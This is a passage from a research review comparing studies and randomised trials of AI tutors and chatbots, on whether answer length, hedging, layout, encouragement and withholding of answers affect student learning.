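None of them tested whether adding accurate caveats, such as the one about the equator, affects learning either. Li and colleagues did find that errors involving faulty logic were easier to detect when the chatbot was less wordy. Several caveats around a weak step in an argument could therefore make that step harder to notice, even though each caveat is there to prevent misunderstanding.

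The evidence on vague AI answers comes mostly from what students say about them. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) had 31 graduate students answer verbal reasoning questions with help from a chatbot with scripted replies. Some replies were deliberately vague and gave no definite answer. Of the 29 students who later said what had affected their comprehension, 72 percent named vague replies and 55 percent named long ones. Accuracy with the chatbot's help averaged 74 percent, but the researchers did not report it separately for each style or test the students again later.

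The case against vagueness is simpler than the case against other hedging, because a pupil can't learn the cause of summer from a sentence that omits it. Deliberately withholding an answer is different when the pupil has enough information to work it out. "Think about which half leans towards the Sun in December" also withholds the answer, but it shows the pupil where to look.

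## What happened when the style of AI explanations was varied and learning was measured?

Two field studies found that students did worse after longer AI messages, but harder problems may explain both results. Giving students the full answer as feedback helped in one randomized experiment and may have hurt in another. None of the studies below compared bullets with prose while keeping the content the same, and few gave people a later test without help.

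### Short, long and encouraging feedback

The experiment closest to the question is a middle-school mathematics trial that Worden and Heffernan (2026) describe in *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing*. It involved 322 students of 11 teachers on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. Students typed short answers to open-ended problems and received AI feedback in one of four styles. GPT-4o wrote short, long or affective feedback (aimed at the student's feelings), and a model trained on teachers' comments wrote the fourth kind. The trial had a crossover design, meaning each student received different treatments at different times, so researchers could compare students with themselves.

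Only affective feedback helped students on both the next problem and later ones. The other styles helped very little or did harm. Worden and Heffernan attribute this to feedback that gave away too much and left students nothing to struggle with. The benefit of affective feedback surprised them, because researchers generally think that students on such platforms ignore encouragement.

A problem from elsewhere in their paper shows how feedback can give too much away. A bakery used 560 kg of sugar last month and 30 percent more this month. A student asked for this month's total answers 168. Short feedback might point out that 168 kg is only the increase. Long feedback might also add 560 and 168, so the student only has to copy 728. Affective feedback might praise the start and suggest another look at the question.

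Worden and Heffernan give no effect sizes for this trial and do not separate the results for short and long feedback, so the trial is not evidence that short feedback teaches more than long feedback. The styles also differed in how much mathematics they contained, so affective feedback may have done better because it encouraged students or because it left them to do the mathematics themselves.

In an earlier trial by the same group, students who received AI feedback were 16 percent more likely to correct their current answer than students who received none, but only 7 percent more likely to succeed on the next problem. The first figure measures assisted performance, and the second comes closer to measuring learning. Several of the studies below measured only assisted performance.

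### Hints first or the answer at once

Withholding the answer had the opposite effect in another experiment. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, randomly assigned 199 American college students to one of two kinds of feedback while they learned when to combine pictures with words in teaching materials. In the direct group, GPT-5 gave the correct answer and an explanation after every attempt. In the sequenced group, it first gave encouragement and a hint, and revealed the answer only if the student kept struggling.

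Everyone took the same 20-point test before and immediately after the practice. Adjusted for scores on the first test, the direct group scored 11.24 and the sequenced group 10.40, a difference of about 0.33 SD. But the sequenced group felt more encouraged (4.39 against 3.95 on a five-point scale) and more independent. They also reported more mental effort, although both groups practised for about the same time.

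Cao and colleagues tried to explain the difference in scores with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of it is associated with other measured differences between the groups. Feeling encouraged accounted for a gain of 0.22 points. Submitting three or more answers to the same task, which may be a sign of guessing, accounted for a loss of 0.19 points. These nearly cancel out, leaving a loss of about 0.9 points unexplained.

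One possible reason is that the sequenced group read fewer explanations. Students in the direct group who answered correctly were still told why the answer was right, while those in the sequenced group received praise and some advice for further study. Eight of the 13 practice tasks were multiple choice, so some students probably guessed correctly and would have benefited from an explanation. The two groups' feedback therefore differed in content as well as in order and tone.

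The two experiments may agree about encouragement, since it went with higher scores in the second one too, but they disagree about whether revealing answers harms learning. Differences between the learners may explain this. Cao and colleagues recruited paid adults with an average age of 32 to study an unfamiliar principle, and research on worked examples suggests that beginners need the full reasoning. Worden's students were doing schoolwork, and some may have needed only a hint.

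### Longer messages and harder problems

The most striking figure on length comes from *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI feedback in an online web development course. Students received the feedback between September 2025 and June 2026 from three successive OpenAI models. The researchers took 4,437 cases in which a student's first attempt at an exercise had failed and received AI feedback, and checked whether the next submission was correct.

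Each additional 205 characters of feedback, or roughly 35 words, went with a change of −0.733 in the log-odds of a correct next submission. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Since e^(−0.733) ≈ 0.48, the odds fell by about half. For a student with a 60 percent chance of success:

- The odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
- With 205 more characters they become 1.5 × 0.48 = 0.72.
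- The chance of success is then 0.72 / 1.72, or about 42 percent.

Longer feedback also went with about 21 percent more remaining attempts and about 25 percent more time before the next submission.

These figures do not show that the extra words did any harm. A misunderstanding about how a database works takes more words to explain than a missing bracket, and it is harder to fix, so the student may fail again whatever the feedback contains. Suppose that students correct simple errors 60 percent of the time and difficult ones 42 percent of the time regardless of the feedback, and that the AI writes 205 more characters about the difficult ones. The data would show the same halving of the odds even though length had no effect.

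The analysis accounted for differences between students and between exercises, so the tendency of hard exercises to attract long feedback does not fully explain the result. But two students can make very different mistakes on the same exercise, and the analysis did not measure how serious each mistake was. Mihaylova and colleagues therefore state that their results do not establish that shortening otherwise equivalent feedback would help.

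Their comparison of two feedback formats is more informative about coverage, because the platform usually chose between the formats at random. One format guided the student through a single issue, while the other gave a broader diagnosis with less guidance towards the solution. At the same length and reading level, the broader diagnosis was associated with fewer remaining attempts in all three periods of the study, though students took longer to resubmit in the first two. This is some evidence that covering more problems does not necessarily hinder students. However, it concerns success on the exercise at hand, and the two formats also differed in how much they revealed.

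Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, found a similar pattern in conversation. They analysed records from an undergraduate course on AI in which students could ask GPT-4o mini for help, and looked at 1,718 points where a student was still confused after an earlier reply. The odds that the student then showed understanding were 20 percent lower for each additional 100 words in the model's next reply, and the odds of renewed confusion were 10 percent higher. Students showed understanding after 16.2 percent of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1 percent of the longest quarter.

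This study has the same problem with cause and effect, since a difficult question can produce both a long reply and lasting confusion. Sharmin and colleagues also measured understanding loosely. They counted students as having understood if they said so or changed topic without showing further confusion, but some who changed topic had probably given up.

The content of the replies also seemed to matter. At a given length, replies with an analogy, a comparison or an example were associated with about twice the odds of understanding, though only 90 replies had one. Encouraging language made no detectable difference, unlike in the ASSISTments trial. The replies averaged 442 words, more than four times as long as answer (b) on the seasons, and they went to students who had already said they were confused. Learners in this course therefore did receive long answers, although these came from GPT-4o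 mini, which is now an old model.

### Variety and repetition

An answer can also be long because it explains one thing several times. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps for each explanation to take a different angle. They gave 971 first-year engineering students short recursive programs, in which a piece of code calls itself, each with three explanations by GPT-4o. In the generic condition, the researchers had run the same request three times, and the explanations largely repeated one another. In the diverse condition, one explanation covered what the code does, another the concept behind it, and the third the program's goal.

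After reading, students answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about each program.

| Program | Open question correct, diverse | Open question correct, generic |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a list of numbers | 47.9% | 40.2% |
| Shuffling a piece of text | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Counting a character | 70.1% | 62.4% |

The group given diverse explanations did about eight percentage points better each time, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). Multiple-choice scores hardly differed on two of the programs, and the generic group scored five points higher on the third. Most students got these questions right in either condition, which left little room for a difference.

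This experiment controlled presentation better than most, because every student saw three plain-text explanations side by side, with the content varying between the two groups. The groups gave similar ratings when asked whether they had received too much information, so the additional angles did not seem to overload anyone. If the benefit is real, a second or third explanation helps more when it adds a new angle than when it repeats the first.

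### Instructions, questions and cues

None of these experiments was designed to vary hedging, but one came close. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) followed 329 students in a university design and programming course for a semester. For the course, students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on their drafts. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of comment: directive, with instructions on what to change; metacognitive, with prompts to reflect, such as "Could slight rewording enhance clarity"; or hybrid, with some of each.

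| Type of comment | Average length of suggestions | Students revised the draft | Estimated quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 83 words | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Metacognitive | 97 words | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Hybrid | 134 words | 27.5% | 3.75 |

A question like "Could slight rewording enhance clarity?" is meant to make the student think, but it leaves unclear whether the wording needs work. Students acted on such comments least often. The hybrid comments were the longest, but their length evidently didn't stop students from using them. They led to the most revisions, though not reliably more than the directive ones.

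None of this affected the quality of the finished work, where the small differences could easily be due to chance. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that most drafts were already good, which left little to improve. The study did not test what the students had learned. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) varied six elements of AI feedback with 321 students and measured their revisions and ratings, but it did not test learning either.

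More elaborate feedback can also fail to help because it does not fit the task. VitalSource adds fill-in-the-blank questions to the electronic textbooks it sells. In *LLM Feedback Isn't Automatically Better*, Johnson, Dittel and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on wrong answers to these questions. The older kind was the same for every wrong answer to a question, and was most often another sentence from the textbook with the same word missing. In the newer kind, GPT-4.1 nano responded to the student's particular mistake in two or three sentences.

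In one example from a law textbook, the student wrote "negligence" where the missing word was "accident". The AI explained why "negligence" did not fit and asked for a word that means an unexpected event that results in harm. The older feedback would have shown a sentence about a worker who saw a psychiatrist for a year following the ____.

The company randomised the feedback across 33,834 wrong first answers from 5,596 students in April and May 2026. With AI messages, 16.5 percent of students got the word right on their next action, compared with 16.9 percent with the older feedback, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer students asked for the answer with AI messages (61.0 percent, compared with 64.3 percent), but those who kept trying mostly got it wrong again.

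According to the paper's subtitle, the older feedback outperformed the AI's, which is a stronger claim than the randomised comparison supports. The claim rests on one type of older feedback, the second sentence with a blank. After seeing it, 18.4 percent of students succeeded, compared with 14.5 percent of those who actually saw an AI message. The researchers did not randomise that comparison. The system could produce a second sentence only for some questions, and it discarded AI messages that contained the answer. The experiment also measured only whether students could find the word on another try at the same question, not whether they remembered it later.

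### Plainer wording

In another large experiment, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to simplify the wording of 31 difficult passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, while trying to keep their content. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults with no background in the subject to read original passages, simplified ones or both, and then asked them multiple-choice questions with five options.

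Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly and readers of the simplified versions 48.2 percent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was much larger for biomedical articles (14.6 points), where the originals were full of technical terms. Scores were lower when people could not look back at the passage, but simpler wording helped about as much. That makes the result more relevant to learning than many of the others here, though people still answered the questions straight after reading.

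The simplified passages were not always shorter. The biggest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease passage that grew from about 90 words to about 115, mainly because Gemini explained terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis". These definitions add information, so even this experiment did not change style alone. A simple penalty on length would discourage such definitions. The people in this study were reading web texts, not asking a tutor questions, but a chat model's answer to a beginner can contain just as many unexplained terms.

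### Outlines and prose

The studies described so far provide little evidence about bullets, partly because several researchers deliberately kept the layout the same. Bernstein and colleagues used plain text throughout, and Alsaiari and colleagues put all comments under the same three headings. That was a sensible way to isolate what they wanted to test, but their results cannot show whether the layout helped or hindered.

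A master's thesis comes closest to comparing outlines with prose, but it is weak evidence. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), 273 psychology students read six passages of about 900 words each. One group then reread each passage for five minutes. A second group spent the same time with the passage next to a ChatGPT study guide in outline form, and a third had a version of the guide with blanks to fill in.

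The guides did not improve memory or comprehension scores compared with rereading, although students enjoyed them more. Students who filled in blanks were less overconfident and did better on test questions that matched the blanks, which is similar to other findings on retrieval practice. Because students with a guide could still read the full prose, the experiment does not show what happens when students have only a list. The guides also left out some information from the passages, so they differed from the prose in content as well as layout.

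Two other student projects add very little. *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension* (Johal, 2026), an undergraduate project, compared summaries written by AI, spoken by AI and written by people. Immediate comprehension did not differ. About four hours later, readers of the AI text seemed to do better than readers of the human text, but some questions on the second quiz were easier, so the comparison is unreliable. *Investigating AI Feedback Design* (Cortes and Sharmin) outlines a pilot study at the University of Delaware that compares brief with extended feedback, and direct advice with questions. This design could separate the effects of length and directness, but the abstract reports no results.

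No study described here tested whether separate groups understood the same AI answer better in bullets or in prose. The claim that bulleted AI answers harm learning is therefore an inference from older research, much of which found that lists and headings help memory. The evidence against exhaustive answers is more direct, but the clearest figures are correlations. The closest test of how hedging affects learning is by Li and colleagues, whose chatbot hedged every reply and had mixed effects.

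A platform the size of VitalSource could run the missing trial inexpensively by randomising the layout of its explanations and asking students a related question a week later. One month of VitalSource's data was enough to estimate a difference in success rates to within about one percentage point.

### The studies compared

| Study | Feature varied | Outcome measured | Result | Did style alone change? |
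|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worden and Heffernan | Short, long, affective or teacher-style feedback | Next and later mathematics problems | Only affective feedback helped consistently; no effect sizes | No, content differed too |
| Cao and colleagues | Hints and encouragement first, or the answer at once | Immediate test out of 20 | 10.40 with hints first, 11.24 with the answer at once | No, content and order differed |
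| Mihaylova and colleagues | Length, not randomised | Next submission correct | Odds about half as high per 205 characters | No, harder errors may draw longer feedback |
| Sharmin and colleagues | Length, not randomised | Signs of understanding in the next message | Odds 20% lower per 100 words | No, harder questions may draw longer replies |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Three different explanations or three similar ones | Questions after reading | About 8 points higher on open questions, not significant after correction | No, content differed; layout did not |
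| Alsaiari and colleagues | Instructions, reflective questions or both | Revisions and quality of work | Fewest revisions after questions; no difference in quality | No, length and content differed |
| Johnson and colleagues | Fixed cues or AI messages about the mistake | Next try at the same question | 16.9% correct with fixed cues, 16.5% with AI messages | No, content differed |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Original or simplified text | Questions straight after reading | 44.3% correct with originals, 48.2% with simplified texts | Nearly, but simplified texts added definitions |
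| Klopukh (master's thesis, weak evidence) | Rereading, or an AI outline beside the text | Test at the end of the experiment | No difference in overall scores | No, the outline was an addition |
| Johal (undergraduate project, weak evidence) | AI text, AI audio or human text | Quizzes at once and after about four hours | No immediate difference; delayed result unreliable | No, author and medium differed |

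## What do trials of whole AI tutors show about answer style?

Students can learn from an AI tutor that guides them in small steps, but a chatbot that gives them answers can leave them worse off than having no chatbot. None of the trials below changed only the length or layout of the replies, so they cannot show how much of either result comes from style. Two of the tutors had instructions to keep their replies very short, and in one large trial most students hardly used the tutor.

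### The same chatbot with and without limits

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high school students in Turkey one of two chatbots, or none, while they practised mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. In each session, a teacher explained the topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took a test without help.

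Both chatbots used GPT-4. The developers told the first, GPT Base, to help the student through the problem and follow their instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer could get it. They told the second, GPT Tutor, to be encouraging and help with a step without giving the full solution. The control group had only textbooks and notes.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the unaided test, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, so the limits removed most of the harm but did not produce a clear gain. This study appears to be the source of the 17 percent figure that *Generativism* cites.

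This trial comes closest of those here to comparing two ways of answering, because both versions used the same underlying model. But they differed in accuracy too. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Tutor also received the correct solutions, to stop it from inventing false information. GPT Base had to work the problems out itself, and GPT-4 was unreliable at maths, so some students may have practised wrong methods. Having the correct solutions may also explain why GPT Tutor helped more during practice even though it revealed less of the answers.

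*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports a related result from seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Participants learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who read the summary reported shallower knowledge and wrote sparser, less original advice. This was true even when the summary and the web pages contained the same core facts, so errors are a less likely explanation for this result.

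Melumad and Yun suggest that a summary spares people the work of finding and combining information, which would have deepened their knowledge, and this fits the research on self-explanation. However, the study compared receiving a synthesis with putting one together, and a synthesis in prose would spare the reader just as much work as one in bullets. People also wrote the advice soon after reading, so the study did not test retention.

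### One-line replies and a human supervisor

The clearest instructions on style come from a trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching, and Eedi is a mathematics platform that many British schools use. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools.

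LearnLM's instructions ruled out most of the habits that AI judges tend to favour. The model was told to write in a "clipped, Socratic style", keep each message to a single line where possible, use plain text without Markdown, ask one question at a time and never give the answer. One sample reply was "How do you find the perimeter of the shape?" For the older students, though, it was also told to explore complex topics in depth. The ban on Markdown may also have been practical, because a chat window that can't display formatting shows the asterisks instead.

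When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive hints that Eedi's staff had written in advance for each common mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each session to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor read every LearnLM message before the student saw it, and could edit or replace it.

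| Questions answered correctly after help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row mostly measures assisted performance, because students had just discussed that question. Human tutors outperformed hints by 26 percentage points there, but by only 4.5 points on the first question of the next unit, which tested a new topic that built on the last. Using only the first row would have greatly overstated how much the students learned.

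LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the new topic is uncertain. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent, and they are almost certain it was better than the hints. Students met the new topic soon after the tutoring, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered weeks later.

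The supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of their edits, 20 percent changed the tone and 44 percent adjusted the pace, often because a student had become impatient with yet another question. One tutor described students who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. Without these edits, the same short questions might have worked less well, because frustrated students could have given up.

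LearnLM had other advantages over a general chatbot. Before each reply, it received the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. A tutor with this information can ask a short question that directly addresses the mistake. The model made only five factual errors in all its drafts.

Interviews with the supervising tutors suggest that LearnLM's questions mattered more than its one-line format. All five tutors interviewed mentioned its Socratic questioning. One had previously tried to identify a student's misconception herself, and noticed that LearnLM instead asked the student to explain their thinking. The human tutors and LearnLM both wrote chat messages, so their layout probably differed less than their questions did.

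An earlier trial by Wang and colleagues, Tutor CoPilot, gave human tutors live suggestions from an AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the suggestions raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. Tutors with the suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Again, the kind of help students received changed more than its layout did.

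### A solution in steps or all at once

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Tennessee. The students spent one class period on NUMI, a platform with videos, practice questions and worked solutions, either with an AI tutor or without AI, and took a test a week later.

NUMI's tutor kept its replies to one or two short chat bubbles and never revealed the final answer. When a student made a mistake, it named the likely misconception and went through the solution step by step, asking a question at each one. Students without the AI saw the whole worked solution at once. In this respect the trial resembles a comparison of a complete answer with the same reasoning in small pieces, but students with the AI could also get a hint before trying a question and ask for a fuller explanation of any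 step.

The researchers also randomised a second feature. Half the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on, which the platform called mastery, while the rest could move on when they liked. Because the two features varied independently, the researchers could see the effect of each one with and without the other. These are the average scores a week later on two questions about the topic the student had practised:

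| | No AI | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move on | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Three correct in a row required | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The AI seems to have helped only when students also had to reach the mastery threshold. Its effects in the two rows differ by 0.085 questions, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Yet students who had both features scored no better than students who had neither. A difference in the same direction, about half as large (0.046), also appears on questions about a topic the students had not practised, so part of the 0.085 may be due to chance differences between the groups.

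Oreopoulos and colleagues consider the first exercise the fairest test, because nearly everyone reached it. Among students with the mastery requirement, 40.2 percent of those with the AI answered the delayed question on it correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those without. On the equivalent question about the unpractised topic, the two groups scored almost the same (34.1 and 33.9 percent). The 3.2-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to +6.5 points. These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the tutor improved learning.

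The gain was 5.9 points on topics that the researchers classed as difficult, and there was no gain on the easier ones. But students without the AI scored higher on the "difficult" topics in the delayed test (44 percent) than on the "easier" ones (30 percent), so it is hard to conclude that the tutor helps most with difficult material.

The tutor had a clearer effect during practice. After a mistake, students without it got their next attempt right 31.7 percent of the time, and the tutor raised this by 8.5 percentage points. But it also added almost three minutes to the average of 5.3 minutes that students took to get back to a correct answer, so students with the tutor attempted fewer questions. A tutor that breaks a solution into steps may teach each step better but leave less time for the rest of the lesson.

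A company that judges its tutor by how many students reach a mastery threshold could mistake better practice results for lasting learning. Among students without the AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right by 28.7 percentage points and led students to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise. But it did not improve their scores a week later.

### A tutor that students seldom asked

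An AI tutor's answer style matters little if students don't read its replies. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khan Academy designed Khanmigo to give hints and guiding questions instead of answers. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which already included some practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

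Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year in mathematics than those in the other grades. In the second year the difference was 0.084 SD. Some students had left the remedial programme by then, so Oreopoulos and Low also estimated the effect on those who took part. Dividing 0.084 by the participation rate of 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD. This estimate is too high if the students who left kept some benefit, because it assumes they kept none.

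Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, focuses on the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That is a fair estimate of what the whole programme might do for a student who stays in it, but it does not measure what the AI tutor added. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in classrooms that used the time efficiently. The new trial found about 0.0072, so practice without the AI tutor could account for the whole effect.

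Records of the second year show why the tutor may have added so little. Nearly all students (96 percent) sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages were usually brief too:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
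| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Only about one message in seven contained a question or the student's own reasoning. A bare answer doesn't always mean poor engagement, though, since a tutor that asks "What is 6 × 8?" can expect "48". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically beside the exercises, and the researchers detected no change in how often students used it.

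*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. The trials included about 350 children, whose schools set aside time for at least two half-hour sessions a week. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the children used the tutor for only minutes a week, and assigning human tutors to encourage them increased use but did not improve achievement.

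Students do use some tutors more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that can talk aloud and draw on a virtual whiteboard. Half of the 6,000 middle school students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. This was not a randomised trial, so the students who used Goblins more may simply have been keener on mathematics. Still, speech and drawing may attract some students who would ignore a text-only tutor, even one with well-written answers.

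### An assistant added to university courses

The most negative result comes from a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. They randomly chose 15 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

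Each instructor could choose a mode that gave direct instruction or one that acted as a tutor, so some students could get straight answers while others got guidance. The average effect therefore combines at least two answer styles and does not show which was better.

Where the trial could compare sections of the same course, students with the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than those without it. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 SD lower, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Their participation in online course activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, was also 0.90 SD lower. Their homework scores did not rise, although homework is where an assistant could most easily have raised performance without improving learning.

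Students' requests may help explain this. About 74 percent sought information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent concerned practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. The assistant may have replaced activities that taught more than it did. But asking for an explanation can be a good way to learn, so these categories do not show that students were avoiding effort.

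One reason to be careful with the size of the loss is that final grades measure more than knowledge. If a course gives marks for joining discussions or handing in quizzes, a student who does less of either gets a lower grade even after learning just as much.

The other reason is that the trial randomised instructors, and instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how well they teach. Suppose that these differences shift the average grade in a section by a standard deviation of 0.4. The gap between two groups of 15 instructors would then have a standard error of

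0.4 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.15 SD,

even with thousands of students in each group. A loss of 0.29 SD would be about two standard errors from zero, which a few strict graders in one group could go a long way towards producing. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by randomising within groups of identical or similar courses. Their figures remain a serious warning, particularly because the assistant also coincided with such a large fall in participation, but they are much less precise than the number of students suggests.

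### An AI lesson against a class

The best-known positive result comes from a physics course at Harvard in 2023. Kestin, Miller and colleagues built an AI tutor for the course and compared it with classes in which students worked actively on problems. Fewer than 200 students took part, according to The Hechinger Report. Half took a lesson at home with the AI while the other half attended class, and they swapped the next week. *One Click Away* summarises the result as roughly double the learning gain with the AI tutor, on a test taken immediately afterwards.

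The classes were a demanding comparison. In the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller calls the course "very, very well taught" and says the teaching had already been revised many times. Each student also had both kinds of lesson, so differences in ability between the two halves of the group are less of a concern than in most of the other trials.

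But a lesson at home with an AI differs from a class in many ways besides the style of explanation. Students can work at their own pace, ask questions without embarrassment and go back over points that others have already understood. The trial could not show that the style of the tutor's replies produced the gain, because no group had the same AI lesson with longer or more heavily formatted replies. It also covered only two lessons and tested students immediately afterwards, so it gives little evidence of how much they remembered by the end of the course.

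Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that chats with students over WhatsApp, in 11 schools in Ghana. Students who had two Rori sessions a week gained about 0.36 SD more than those who had none, a much larger effect than Khanmigo's. The sessions were in addition to normal lessons, so part of the benefit may be due to the extra practice.

### Why these results can't be credited to style

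The tutors in these trials differed from what they were compared with in several ways at once.

| Tutor | Instructions about answers | What else came with it | Result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (Bastani and colleagues) | Follow the student's instructions | No solutions supplied | 17% lower than with notes and textbook |
| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Hints and encouragement, no full solution | Correct solutions supplied | About the same as with notes and textbook |
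| LearnLM (LearnLM Team) | One line, plain text, one question at a time, no answer | Human approval of every message, known misconceptions | 66.2% on the next topic, against 60.7% with human tutors |
| NUMI (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | One or two short bubbles, one step at a time, no final answer | Hints before attempts, automatic help after mistakes | 40.2% a week later, against 37.0% without AI (with mastery rule) |
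| Khanmigo (Oreopoulos and Low) | Hints and questions, no answers | Practice at each student's level | 0.06 SD higher per year than usual remedial teaching |
| Maryland assistant (Liu and colleagues) | Direct or tutoring mode, as the instructor chose | Course materials, less use of other activities | Grades 0.37 SD lower within the same course |

Short replies tend to go with withholding the answer, partly because a question or a hint takes fewer words than a solution. They also tend to go with a fixed order of steps and with software that already knows the student's mistake. When one tutor has all of these features and the alternative has none, a trial measures only their combined effect:

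difference = brevity + withheld answers + order of steps + knowledge of the mistake.

If such a tutor beats a plain chatbot by 6 points, each of the four features might have contributed 1.5 points. Or withholding answers might have added 4 points, the order of steps 3 and knowledge of the mistake 1, while brevity took away 2. The trial would give the same result in both cases, but in the second the company could improve its tutor by letting it write more.

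Features can also change one another's effects, so simply adding those effects up is too simple. In the NUMI trial, the AI's effect on the practised topic was slightly negative (−0.04 questions) without the mastery rule and slightly positive (+0.04) with it. Similarly, a short reply could help a student who has a textbook open but leave another student stuck.

The same reasoning applies to layout. A chatbot with no limits might answer the question about the seasons with seven bullets, while a guarded tutor asks in one plain sentence which half of the Earth leans towards the Sun in December. If students learn more from the guarded tutor, it is probably because they had to think about the tilt, and the lack of bullets may not have mattered. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one given the full explanation in plain prose and the other given the hint as a list, with the fact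 about June in one bullet and the question about December in the next.

The evidence about withholding answers is better, but not uniform. The Turkish trial supports withholding them, and the LearnLM and NUMI results are at least consistent with it. But in Cao and colleagues' experiment, adults new to the topic learned more when the AI gave them the answer and an explanation at once. Many students in the tutor trials, by contrast, had already had a lesson on the topic or could watch a video about it, so a hint was often enough to help them use what they had been taught.

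None of the trials varied hedging either. LearnLM was instructed to write direct messages, and the platform gave it enough information to be right nearly every time, so hedging was rarely needed. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject does not have that advantage.

A tutor's design can also keep these habits from reaching students. Students on Eedi and NUMI were very unlikely to see a seven-bullet answer in the chat, because the designers had limited each reply to a line or a couple of chat bubbles. *TeachLM* found that instructions to be brief only partly worked in long conversations, but Eedi's tutoring sessions were short and had a supervisor who could catch replies that ran too long. Students who use a general chat model on their own have no such limits unless they ask for short replies.

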